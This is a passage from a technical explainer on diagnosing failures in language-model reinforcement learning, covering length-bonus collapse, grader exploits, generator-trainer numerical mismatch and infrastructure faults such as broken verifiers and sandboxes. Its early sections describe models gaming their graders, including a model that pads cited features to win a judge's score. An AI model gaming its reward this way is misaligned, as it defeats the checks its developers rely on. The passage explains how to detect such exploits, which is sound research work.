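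A bigger problem is that the formula Lee and colleagues print gives a wrong answer a reward of −weight × (1 − length/limit), so the shortest wrong answers lose the most. If the runs used that formula, the term encouraged longer wrong answers and should have worked against the collapse. The timing fits this reading, because the collapse came later at higher weights. Lee and colleagues date it to step 600 with a weight of 0.01, step 800 with 0.05 and step 1,000 with 0.10. There is only one run at each weight, but the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared, looks at least as likely a cause as this term.

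That bonus did harm even in the run classed as stable. The model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder problem set, was 33.2 per cent at step 1,200, compared with 55.3 per cent before training.

The collapse would also have shown up in the measured reward. With no length term on wrong answers, the reward is accuracy × (1 + 0.3 × (1 − length/8,192)), leaving out the format bonus. Estimated roughly from the MATH-500 figures, it starts at 0.97, rises to 1.03 in the first run and falls to 0.76 in the second. GRPO's normalisation may again be responsible for the fall. On a problem that the model always solves, the shortest response gets a full-sized advantage even if its bonus is only slightly larger, so the updates can keep shortening answers after the average reward has begun to fall.

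Lee and colleagues' remedy reduces the bonus whenever accuracy drops and measures length against a recent average. It scored 88.4 per cent with 2,134 tokens.

### Re-grading the same responses

The clearest sign of a proxy failure is a widening gap between the measured reward and an independent grader's score on the same responses. The responses need to be the same because a gap between training reward and a held-out score can also come from overfitting or a different mix of prompts. In a policy failure, the two graders' scores should fall together. If the gap appears in one step and affects old responses as well as new ones, the cause is more likely a change in the grading software than an exploit.

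The warning sign is a gap between the reward and the independent score that grows from checkpoint to checkpoint while the independent score stalls or falls. A constant gap is not a warning in itself. The language-model judge in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment scored responses at 0.884 before training, when their true score was 0.731, and did no measurable harm. A modest sample is enough to detect a growing gap. If two pass-or-fail graders disagree on 10 per cent of 400 responses, the standard error of the gap is at most 1.6 percentage points.

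The test is weakest when the second grader makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose correct responses fall from 60 to 50 per cent during training and exploits rise from 5 to 45 per cent. The first grader accepts every exploit and the second accepts 80 per cent of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 60% | 50% |
| Accepted by the first grader | 65% | 95% |
| Accepted by the second grader | 64% | 86% |
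| Gap between the graders | 1 point | 9 points |

Both graders' scores improve greatly, and the gap between them reveals less than a quarter of the exploits. Two language models judging the same criteria could easily overlap this much in the exploits they miss. Gao and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own experiment, because reward models tend to resemble one another and the gold model may not be a realistic substitute for people.

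Even a grader with perfect information can miss an exploit if its score is a poor summary. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access policies that were not in its training data. The model cited almost every feature and tied for the lowest precision among the models compared. Yet it had the highest overall score, 0.779 compared with 0.728 for the model before reinforcement learning, because the score penalised padding too little on those policies. Reporting precision and recall separately revealed the problem.

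They also describe a way to test a grader before relying on it. An engineer writes responses of known quality, including padded and incomplete ones, and counts how often the grader prefers the worse of two. The check based only on the decision preferred the worse response 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and the one based on whether the cited features were enough did so 20.8 per cent of the time. The test requires no training run and works equally well on the second grader, but it covers only the exploits that someone has thought to include.

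A second grader of a different kind is less likely to share the first one's errors. For example, running the code can check a judge that grades code by reading it, and a person can check either. Reading the responses on which the two graders disagree will show which one is wrong. Both graders can also wrongly accept the same response, so a person needs to read a sample of the responses that both accept.

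## When the generator and the trainer disagree

A run can crash because the generator and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same text, even when the grader is sound, the responses are varied and the updates are conservative. The trainer then learns from responses sampled from a slightly different policy.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) came to suspect this mismatch by elimination. Their crashed tool-use training runs included four GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, with 1,024 responses per step. The gradient norm exploded in all four, and the standard fixes did not help. The runs with only one update per batch also failed, so stale rollouts could not be the whole cause. Other explanations remained possible, and the researchers have since limited their claims to the runs that support them. Later experiments test the mismatch directly.

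### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.008. Software usually keeps running totals in a finer format, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

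The generator and the trainer add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The generator's kernels are built to produce tokens quickly, while the trainer's must also support calculating gradients. A single kernel's results can also vary. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, changing the batch size can make a kernel split its sums differently, and some fast kernels give different results even for identical inputs.

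The paper follows one sentence written by Qwen3-8B, which begins "The problem states that". The generator and the trainer agree closely on most of the words, but at "that", the trainer gave the highest probability, 56 per cent, to a colon followed by a line break.

Using different number formats for generation and training can widen the gap. Some systems generate text in FP8, an 8-bit format, to save time, but train in BF16, a 16-bit format. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025), written by developers of the SGLang generator, reports that this combination causes a wider gap in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using FP8 in both programs removed the part of the gap caused by the difference in format.

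Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable because a rounding difference can switch a token to other experts, just as a small update can. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a small mixture-of-experts model with a dense model, which sends every token through the same weights. Among the likeliest candidate tokens at 6,000 positions, the generator's and the trainer's log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 9.87 per cent of candidates in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.003 per cent in the dense one.

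On average, the programs chose different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers. At the 8 per cent of positions where they agreed in every layer, the variance of the gap was still about half its overall value and nine times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues therefore call routing a major amplifier of the mismatch rather than its only source. They also note that different expert choices earlier in the text could have affected the positions where the programs agreed.

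### How a small gap adds up

The gap on a token is

δ = log(training probability) − log(generating probability)

If δ is 0.001 for a token, the ratio of its two probabilities is about 1.001. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so these gaps add up. If every token in an 8,000-token response has a gap of 0.001, the total is 8 and the ratio for the response is e^8, or about 3,000. If the gaps have the same size but random signs, they mostly cancel. The total is then typically about 0.09 in either direction, which moves the ratio only about 9 per cent from 1.

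Larger random gaps can still cause trouble. Li and Liu (2025) show that when the trainer weights each response by its exact ratio, the variance of the update can grow like (1 + c)^T, where T is the number of tokens and c measures the spread of the ratio on one token. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, found that the standard deviation of the token ratio rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 while they trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

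If gaps on different tokens are independent, the average squared ratio for 8,000-token responses rises from 5 to about 290. A batch of 2,048 such responses, the number Dong and colleagues sampled at each step, would be as informative as 410 equally weighted responses at the start and 7 later on. This is why hardly anyone uses the exact ratio for a whole response, although it is the unbiased correction.

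A large disagreement on a single token can also destabilize training. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, reports that collapse often began with one or a few tokens to which the generator gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer as little as 0.01. On the other tokens in the same response, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. The mismatched tokens have large gradients because the trainer gives them a low probability. The number of responses per batch that contained a token with a difference above 0.4 rose along with entropy and the gradient norm.

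The size of δ also depends on how confident the model is. Yu and colleagues separate confidence from disagreement with the formula

ratio = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. Suppose ε = 1. If p = 0.5, the ratio is 1.86, but if p = 0.99, it is only 1.02. The typical size of ε varied by a factor of less than two between the most and least confident tokens, while the typical size of δ varied by a factor of more than 100,000. A rise in δ can therefore mean that the programs disagree more or that the model has become less sure of its tokens, and logging ε as well distinguishes the two.

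### Removing the gap

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests whether the mismatch can cause a crash by itself. It introduces VeXact, a generator that uses the trainer's own model code and kernels that always add numbers in the same order, so its probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The paper then compares the same training done with VeXact and with vLLM, an ordinary generator.

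The first comparison used REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clip, so neither stale rollouts nor the gap in PPO's clip could affect the result. The vLLM run on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is the crash described earlier, in which training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, training reward kept rising and reached 0.753. The AIME 2024 score reached 0.534 with VeXact but fell to 0.067 with vLLM. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

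This comparison is the strongest evidence that a numerical gap can cause a crash, because the two runs differed only in the generator. It doesn't show how common such crashes are, since the large model was trained on one dataset, with an algorithm that was chosen because it lacks the safeguards most systems use.

The second comparison used GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch. GRPO needs the probability that each token had when the generator wrote it. Either the trainer recomputes this probability from the saved weights, or the generator passes along the value it used.

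| Old probabilities | Training reward | KL estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (VeXact) | Stays near 0.93 | Close to zero throughout |
| Recomputed by the trainer | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, then drops to near zero after step 1,665 | Nearly flat for the first 700 steps |
| Passed through from vLLM | Falls to about 0.4 | Rise noticeably |

VeXact remained the most stable option with two other random seeds, with another set of maths problems and with a small Llama model. Neither way of getting the old probabilities was safe with vLLM, although the run with passed-through probabilities never fell to zero.

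### Why the usual KL estimates missed it

The KL estimates in these runs compare the current policy with the policy that generated the batch. With recomputation, the trainer computes both probabilities. If the generator assigned a token a probability of 0.40 and the trainer assigns it 0.50, the recomputed ratio before any update is 0.50/0.50 = 1 and the KL estimate is zero. The estimate therefore measures how far the updates have moved the policy, but not how much the generator and trainer disagree. The KL curve could have stayed flat for 700 steps while the reward fell by half.

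The paper concludes that average KL is not enough to detect the early stages of this failure. It also follows from the algebra that any estimate using only the trainer's probabilities will miss the mismatch, however it is averaged. Software that saves the generator's probabilities can compute δ directly, with no extra work beyond the recomputation.

The gradient norm was also a poor warning. In the REINFORCE runs it jumped as the reward fell, but in the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities the reward fell first. A skew in the loss appeared earlier. Tokens with negative advantages contributed more to the error than tokens with positive ones, so the errors did not cancel out across the batch.

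Using the generator's probabilities in the denominator of the ratio makes the mismatch visible, but the mismatch then takes up part of the clipping range. In the example, the ratio is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 before any update. This exceeds the usual limit of 1.2, so if the token has a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient before the policy has changed.

The paper attributes the failure of the passed-through run to the trainer computing the gradient from its own version of the policy, so an update can improve that version without improving the one that generates the responses. To check this, the researchers trained the model on GSM8K for 10 steps and looked at whether each token's probability moved in the direction of its advantage. The probability moved the wrong way for 17.3 per cent of tokens with vLLM and for none with VeXact.

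The zero is hard to take literally, because responses to one prompt often begin with the same words. If one response is right and another wrong, a shared opening token can't become both more and less likely, so the count must have left out such cases or combined them somehow. The difference between the two generators is still informative, but the 17.3 per cent figure covers only the first 10 steps of a separate test and is weak evidence about the later steps in which the reward collapsed.

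### What makes the gap grow

Two groups of researchers found that the mismatch grew during training, though one might expect it to stay the same if it came only from rounding. They give different reasons for the growth.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch between the generator and the trainer is an optimisation problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with one update per batch. Around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch surged. The gradient norm had also been rising, which they take as a sign that noise was replacing signal. When they cut the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, the mismatch stayed small. The generator and its kernels were unchanged, so rounding alone can't explain the difference.

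Using a lower learning rate from the start slows training, so Zhang and colleagues start high and halve the rate at regular intervals. They chose the interval based on response length, which jumped from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 around step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, response length jumped at step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best.

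From these results they recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which length jumps. They derived the factor from the same two models on which they tested it, so it is only a reasonable first guess for another model. They argue theoretically that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the response length. Tripling the length would multiply this upper bound by nine, but the actual error could be far below it.

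Their measure of the gap sums log-probabilities over a response, so it can rise when responses get longer even if the gap per token stays the same. But length can't explain when the gap jumped, because length had jumped about 190 steps earlier. A damaged policy might explain the timing. If the policy had already begun to write improbable text, the generator and the trainer would disagree more about that text, and the gap would be a result of the collapse.

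Dong and colleagues trace the growth to errors in how much credit each token gets. Their starting run clipped whole responses, as GSPO does, and its gap did not grow abnormally. When they multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 3, 2 or even 1.2, the gap grew, and it grew faster with larger multipliers. Setting those tokens' weights to zero also made it grow. But the gap did not grow when they multiplied every token's weight by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

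The study's most useful comparison is between the last two changes. A consistent 20 per cent error on unlikely tokens caused growth, but random errors of about the same size on all tokens did not. Random errors cancel over many updates, whereas a consistent error keeps pushing the weights in the same direction.

Ordinary token-level clipping may also introduce such an error, because it drops some tokens from a response and keeps the rest. In Dong and colleagues' runs, a tighter upper limit on the ratio made the gap grow faster. At step 400, the tightest limit dropped only 0.35 per cent of tokens and the loosest 0.13 per cent. Clipping whole responses dropped 8.5 per cent at the same step without abnormal growth in the gap, so the number of dropped tokens can't explain the growth. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with altered weights, because changing the limit also changes which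 tokens the policy learns from.

These findings are compatible because each concerns a different part of a feedback loop. The generator and the trainer disagree slightly from the start, which biases the update. The biased update moves the weights to where the two disagree more, which biases the next update further. An exact generator removes the initial disagreement, a lower learning rate makes each biased step smaller so the disagreement grows more slowly, and a better weighting of tokens reduces the bias. Each of these changes could prevent a crash without addressing the whole loop.

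Both the numerical gap and the learning rate may therefore contribute to the collapse, even though a lower learning rate and VeXact each succeeded. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' run with VeXact at the higher learning rate would tell us more. If the run still collapsed, the mismatch could not have been the cause. Testing Dong and colleagues' altered weights with VeXact would show whether such weights harm a policy when there is no gap to enlarge.

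*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the part of the gap caused by stale weights from the part caused by numerical differences between the programs. The paper finds that the numerical part originates in the software and stays roughly fixed during training. Some reports of a growing mismatch could therefore reflect staleness, which depends on how fast the policy changes.

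This can't account for everything, because Zhang and colleagues made one update per batch and Dong and colleagues compared the two programs with the same saved weights, so neither measured staleness. Dong and colleagues' dense model fits a fixed numerical gap, since the spread of its ratios grew by only 2 per cent, but in their mixture-of-experts model the spread grew by 88 per cent over the same number of updates. Rounding errors may stay about the same size while the router becomes more sensitive to them, but nobody has tested this by fixing the router's choices in those runs. Until someone does, measuring the gap once at the start of training is not a safe substitute for measuring it regularly, at least in a mixture-of-experts model.

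### Truncating and masking the ratio

The most common remedies leave the mismatch in place and change how much each token counts. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies a token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's, up to a limit. In the example with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, the multiplier is 1.25. If an update then raises the trainer's probability to 0.55, the recomputed ratio is 0.55/0.50 = 1.10 and the total weight is 1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375. This equals the passed-through ratio, 0.55/0.40, but the clip now applies only to the 1.10, so the mismatch no longer uses up the clipping range.

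Masked importance sampling drops a token or a response when its importance ratio is too extreme. *LongCat-Next* reports that strictly filtering such tokens kept noisy data out of training, while the other approaches tested only delayed the surge in entropy by a few steps.

If one of these corrections stops a crash, that suggests the mismatch was causing harm through the token weights. If none does, the result is harder to interpret, because the corrections may have been too weak or applied at the wrong level. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, token-level TIS with a limit of 2 was the only such correction that prevented the collapse, and most of the others eventually failed more completely than the uncorrected run. In the VeXact experiments, truncating token ratios and also rejecting whole responses with a large accumulated mismatch worked best, and closely followed the exact run.

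Rejecting responses worked better using the gap between the generator and the trainer at the same weights than using the full ratio between the current policy and the generator. The full ratio also reflects ordinary learning, so a filter based on it can reject responses just because the policy has changed.

Li and Liu explain why no single level of weighting is best in every case. Token-level weights correct the choice of the next token but do not correct for the generator having also written the preceding text, which leaves a bias that can grow with the square of the response length. A whole-response weight avoids this bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with length, so it needs truncation, which brings some bias back. Either choice may be adequate when responses are short or the gap between generator and trainer is small.

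Yu and colleagues compared several remedies on three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five maths benchmarks, over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS, limit of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
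| IcePop (drops tokens outside a range) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| FP16 in both programs | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated limit | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated limit is Yu and colleagues' own method. It applies one threshold to ε, so the limit on the ratio is tighter for tokens with a high trainer probability. The limit is 2.15 when that probability is 0.5 and about 1.02 when it is 0.99. The method has the highest average on all three models, but leads IcePop by less than one point on each. The uncorrected runs also ended above their starting points, so the table compares accuracy in runs that did not crash and can't show which method best prevents crashes.

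A correction that is too strict can itself cause a crash. When Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS limit from 2 to 1.13 on Qwen1.5-MoE, average accuracy fell to 8.9 per cent, far below the starting model's. The stricter limit truncated only slightly more tokens than the calibrated one (4.3 per cent against 3.8 per cent), but it took most of the weight from tokens the model was unsure about. This supports Dong and colleagues' argument, because a consistent error on uncertain tokens again did far more harm than the number of affected tokens would suggest.

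### Changing the arithmetic

FP16 is a 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits of precision than BF16, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. If switching both the generator and the trainer to FP16 stops a crash, rounding was probably part of the cause. The evidence that FP16 helps is mixed. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites two earlier studies in which FP16 made training more stable. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 run had, and their learning-rate schedule stabilised it. In Yu and colleagues' table, FP16 changed results by at most 0.3 points compared with no correction.

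Zhang and colleagues conclude from the FP16 result that the mismatch is more than a precision problem. The result fits a feedback loop that can grow from even a very small gap, but it also fits a policy failure in which too high a learning rate caused the mismatch. Switching to FP16 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it shrinks the gap without closing it.

Routing replay tests a narrower cause, that the generator and the trainer choose different experts for the same token. The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. If this removes the largest gaps, the different choices were producing them. If large gaps remain, the cause lies in the kernels or the number format. Yu and colleagues' measurements suggest that some gap would remain, though the researchers only observed cases where the two programs happened to choose the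 same experts and did not force them to. Replay also requires the system to store and transfer the expert choices for every token in every layer.

### Removing the drift

Score centring, which *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* credits to Marek and Ryabinin, corrects the update without using ratios. Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but the generator picks A 60 per cent of the time. Choosing A pushes A's raw score up by 0.5 times the advantage, and choosing B pushes it down by 0.5 times the advantage. If both choices have an advantage of 1, the average push should be zero, because neither token is better. With the generator's samples it is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so A becomes more likely even though both choices have the same advantage.

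Score centring subtracts this average of 0.1 from each push before multiplying by the advantage. Choosing A now pushes by 0.4 and choosing B by −0.6, so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, makes the average advantage zero over a group, but after a promising opening most continuations still have a positive advantage, so the drift remains. If score centring stabilises a run that crashes without it, the harm probably came from this drift.

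Score centring seems less suited to stale rollouts, where the gap widens as the policy moves, than to a fixed numerical gap. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* shows that score centring's updates exceed those of importance sampling by an amount that includes the squared product of the learning rate and the number of steps. Marek and Ryabinin found that the effect of PPO's clip also depended on the type of gap. The clip helped against staleness but failed against numerical mismatch.

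Training with exact kernels is the clearest test. With VeXact, δ is zero for every token, so if the crash persists, it must have another cause. If the crash disappears across several seeds, the mismatch was probably the cause. Exact kernels are slower because they always add in the same order and can't adapt to the batch size. If a full run would be too slow, a team can restart from a checkpoint shortly before the crash and run both generators for a few hundred steps. This test would miss damage already present in the checkpoint, so an earlier restart is more informative if there is enough compute.

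## Faults in grading, prompts, masks and environments

The software around the model can also fail in more ordinary ways. A grader can time out, a disk can fill up, or the trainer can update the model on text the model didn't write. Some of these faults only make the reported reward wrong. Others also feed the wrong reward into the update, and a few corrupt the update even though the reward is correct.

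| Fault | Measured reward | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor rejects a correct form | Too low | Penalises correct answers in that form |
| Grader times out and records zero | Too low | Penalises whatever is slow to grade |
| Length limit cuts off the response | Too low if the response would have been right | Penalises length |
| Sandbox or tool breaks | Too low | Penalises actions that had nothing to do with the failure |
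| Evaluation formats prompts differently | Correct, but the held-out score is too low | Unaffected |
| Loss includes tool output | Correct | Changes the probability of text that the model didn't write |
| Generator never receives new weights | Flat | Uses responses from an outdated model |

The harm from a false zero depends on which responses receive it. If the grader gives zero to every response in a group, the reward falls, but the group has zero variance, so the policy only loses some training data. If the grader gives zero to only some of the correct responses, GRPO penalises those and reinforces the other correct ones, so the policy learns whatever distinguishes the two sets.

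### Correct answers that the grader rejects

A verifier can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose stored answer was 448/15625. The model wrote 0.028672, which is the same number, but an exact-match check rejected it. On 500 problems from MATH-500, the paper's rule-based verifier rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

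Other measurements suggest that this is common. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based verifiers reject 14 per cent of correct responses on average, and make more errors when the answers take varied forms. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a verifier had marked wrong, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of them were right. That figure is 38.5 per cent of the rejections, not of all correct answers, and it may be somewhat high because language models often accept wrong answers, as the one tested on MATH-500 did in 168 of 500 cases.

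A verifier's settings matter as much as the choice of verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including an audit of four configurations of widely used maths verifiers. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. A library upgrade that changed such settings could therefore move the reward sharply from one step to the next. One configuration also accepted answers off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

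False rejections affect training. *TinyV* sends rejected answers to a small second verifier, which raised the final score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6 per cent longer, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also describe policies that adapt to the fault, including a model that began to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. The reward then recovers, so the chart no longer shows the fault even though it still affects the model's behaviour.

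Verma warns that a more lenient extractor, which takes the last number in a response, may pick up an intermediate result, and recommends requiring the answer in a marked box. But Verma's sample code rejects any response with more than one box, so a response that boxes both an intermediate result and a correct final answer gets no credit. Verma also warns that the trainer may silently record zero if a reward function returns no value. During development, it is safer to stop the run when this happens.

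### Timeouts that favour short answers

Suppose a grader times out after a fixed period and records zero, and this happens to 20 per cent of correct answers. The policy writes short and long answers equally often. Long answers are correct more often, but the grader also times out on them more often.

| | Short answers | Long answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 55% | 65% | 60% |
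| Share of correct answers that time out | 7% | 31% | 20% |
| Measured reward | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Measured reward if 20% of each timed out | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Long answers are 10 points more accurate, but short answers earn 0.06 more reward, so the policy learns to write short answers. If it ends up writing only short answers, measured reward rises from 0.48 to 0.51 while accuracy falls from 60 to 55 per cent. Correct answers lost to timeouts fall from 12 to 4 per cent of all responses, so the fault seems to be clearing up even though it is lowering accuracy.

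The last row shows the same number of timeouts spread evenly. Long answers still earn more, by 0.08 instead of 0.10, so the policy learns the right preference more slowly. Gupta and Joshi give the general rule for errors that are independent of the response: they multiply the difference in expected reward by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

which is 0.8 here. Their review finds that random errors mostly slow learning, but there are exceptions. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent flipped, although J was still 0.4.

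A time limit can also be a deliberate part of the task. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains groups of up to nine agents under a wall-clock limit to encourage them to work in parallel. With such a limit, a slow server can lower the reward for the same behaviour unless the system corrects for the delay.

### Responses cut off at the length limit

A length limit acts like a timeout, cutting off every response that exceeds it. When He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40 per cent of responses were cut off in the first steps. These scored zero even if they would have reached the correct answer. Accuracy among finished responses began to improve only after step 100, so reward rose early on because more responses finished within the limit.

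A very low limit on response length stops learning. In Verma's first run on Countdown, a number puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response. No attempt could succeed, so no group contained a useful difference in reward. A later version with a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about 3 per cent of responses and reached a reward of 2.96 out of roughly 3.

One remedy is to leave truncated responses out of the update. *DAPO* reports that this made training much more stable, because a penalty for truncation can punish sound reasoning for being long. But *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that it helped at short length limits, helped less at 16,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 24,000. In the last stage of training, penalising truncated responses instead raised the model's scores on four benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.9 points.

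*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) suggests why. At a limit of 20,000 tokens, most truncated responses were unproductive, so they usually deserved a low reward. Excluding them also led the model to write longer responses. A penalty for truncation is therefore mostly fair when the limit is generous, but under a tight limit it is mostly a grading error. Excluding truncated responses is also risky, since nearly all responses in the *EasyPPO* run came to exceed the limit.

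### Sandboxes and tools that break

Agents that write software usually run their code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the training system creates for each attempt. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) gives the best-documented account of sandbox faults. Early training runs for the team's programming agent often crashed or improved slowly. The team blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it. An audit then found that about 16 per cent of sampled trajectories contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

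Two faults each affected 6 to 7 per cent of the data. In the first, large sandbox images had filled the disks to about 95 per cent, and the constant clean-up slowed some sandboxes until they timed out. In the second, some environment variables overrode the system's settings, so some verifiers read the wrong values and returned wrong verdicts. A rarer fault could leave the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps, corrupting the reward for the whole trajectory.

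The repairs reduced each of the two main faults to less than 1 per cent of the data. The overall rate of sandbox errors fell below 2 per cent, and training collapses happened about a tenth as often. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the sandbox had caused many of the collapses. But the report compares earlier and later training without isolating the repairs from other changes, so it can't show how much of the improvement they caused.

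When the software detects a sandbox failure, it should remove the affected response before computing advantages, as Pu and colleagues do. Suppose three responses are correct and a server fault ends the fourth. Scoring the fourth as zero gives it an advantage of −1.73 and each correct response +0.58. If the software removes the fourth response only from the loss, after computing advantages, the correct responses keep their +0.58, which comes entirely from the fault. If it removes the fourth response first, the three remaining rewards are equal and their advantages are zero.

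*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a similar repair for an industrial programming model that was learning from infrastructure failures as if they were its own. The training software now retries a fixed list of system failures. If it still can't judge a response, it assigns a special value outside the normal reward range and excludes the response from the group's statistics and the loss. The reward chart must exclude it too. If the special value were −100, including it for 1 per cent of responses would lower the plotted average by about 1.

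The fixed list matters because agents can cause failures themselves. An agent's infinite loop and an overloaded server both end in a timeout. If the software excluded every timeout, an agent that got stuck would avoid the negative advantage that a wrong answer receives. Pu and colleagues therefore score timeouts caused by the agent as zero and exclude only those caused by the system. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two exactly when an agent can run any code inside the environment.

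Tasks can also be defective. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes tasks with wrong reference answers, contradictory tests or leaked solutions, which can make the reward too high or too low. A model trained on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from the unfiltered collection scored lower on average than the paper's own model. The filtered tasks may have differed in other ways too, so bad verifiers may not account for the whole gap.

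Files left over from one attempt can affect the next. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found that messages left in a test mailbox had contaminated some early episodes. It also found six cases in which a checker had rejected correct behaviour because it looked for an exact string. The developers corrected the checkers and re-scored the saved rollouts without running the agent again.

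### Prompts that change between programs

A chat template is the code that turns a conversation into one string for the model, with markers that show who wrote each part. If training and evaluation use different templates, the evaluation prompts are unfamiliar to the model. Verma's failure catalogue describes the result as rising training reward, a falling evaluation score, and many formatting errors in evaluation but none in training, all from the first step. Verma recommends storing a fingerprint of the template with each run and building evaluation prompts with the training code.

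In this case the training signal is sound, but the team may discard a good model because of the false alarm. The token limit can cause the same kind of error. In one of Verma's evaluations, the model used all 512 of its tokens on reasoning, and the extractor took an intermediate number as the answer. With reasoning mode off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and strict extraction, the trained model scored 90.5 per cent and the starting model 89.5. That difference is well within the margin of error for 200 problems, so the apparent failure was an evaluation fault, and training had made little measurable difference.

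A template fault between the generator and the trainer is more serious because it changes the update. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "unable" as "un" and "able", but converting the text back into tokens might produce the single token "unable". The trainer would then adjust the probability of a token that the generator never sampled. The KwaiKAT team observed this kind of mismatch in about 40 per cent of samples on tasks of around 200 turns.

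If turns are independent, one error in every 390 turns is enough to produce such a high share, because 1 − (389/390)^200 is about 0.40. A test with five turns would show drift in only 1.3 per cent of samples, so engineers could easily miss it. The team removed the drift by sending tokens directly to the generator instead of text through its chat interface.

### Learning from the wrong tokens

A rollout that uses tools contains text from both the model and the tools, so the trainer needs a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens to learn from. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens and its tools return 4,500. Without a mask, nine tenths of the tokens in the update come from the tools. Many of these tokens have low probability under the policy, so their gradients are large.

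Verma lists two symptoms, a falling held-out score and a model that recites retrieved text, and attributes them to the model learning to imitate its tools. That explanation fits supervised training, which makes every token in the loss more likely. GRPO makes tool output more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, so the effects partly cancel. The remaining effect could still disturb the policy, but it would not necessarily teach the model to invent search results.

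The mask can also include too many tokens or too few. Verma relays a report that verl counted padding as part of the response when an episode never produced an end marker. Padding is filler that makes all sequences in a batch the same length. This fault would grow as more responses reached the length limit, so it could worsen an existing decline. Conversely, a missing marker in Qwen3.5's template could give TRL's supervised trainer an empty mask, leaving the model no tokens to learn from.

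Simple checks catch most of these errors. The mask should have the same length as the token sequence, include at least one token and exclude all tool output and padding. Printing one rollout with its mask takes less than a minute. Errors in the calculation itself are harder to find. Bajaj argues that no training measurement could have revealed the TRL ratio bug. Engineers can look for such errors by running the trainer on a tiny batch and comparing the update with one worked out by hand.

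### Weights that never reach the generator

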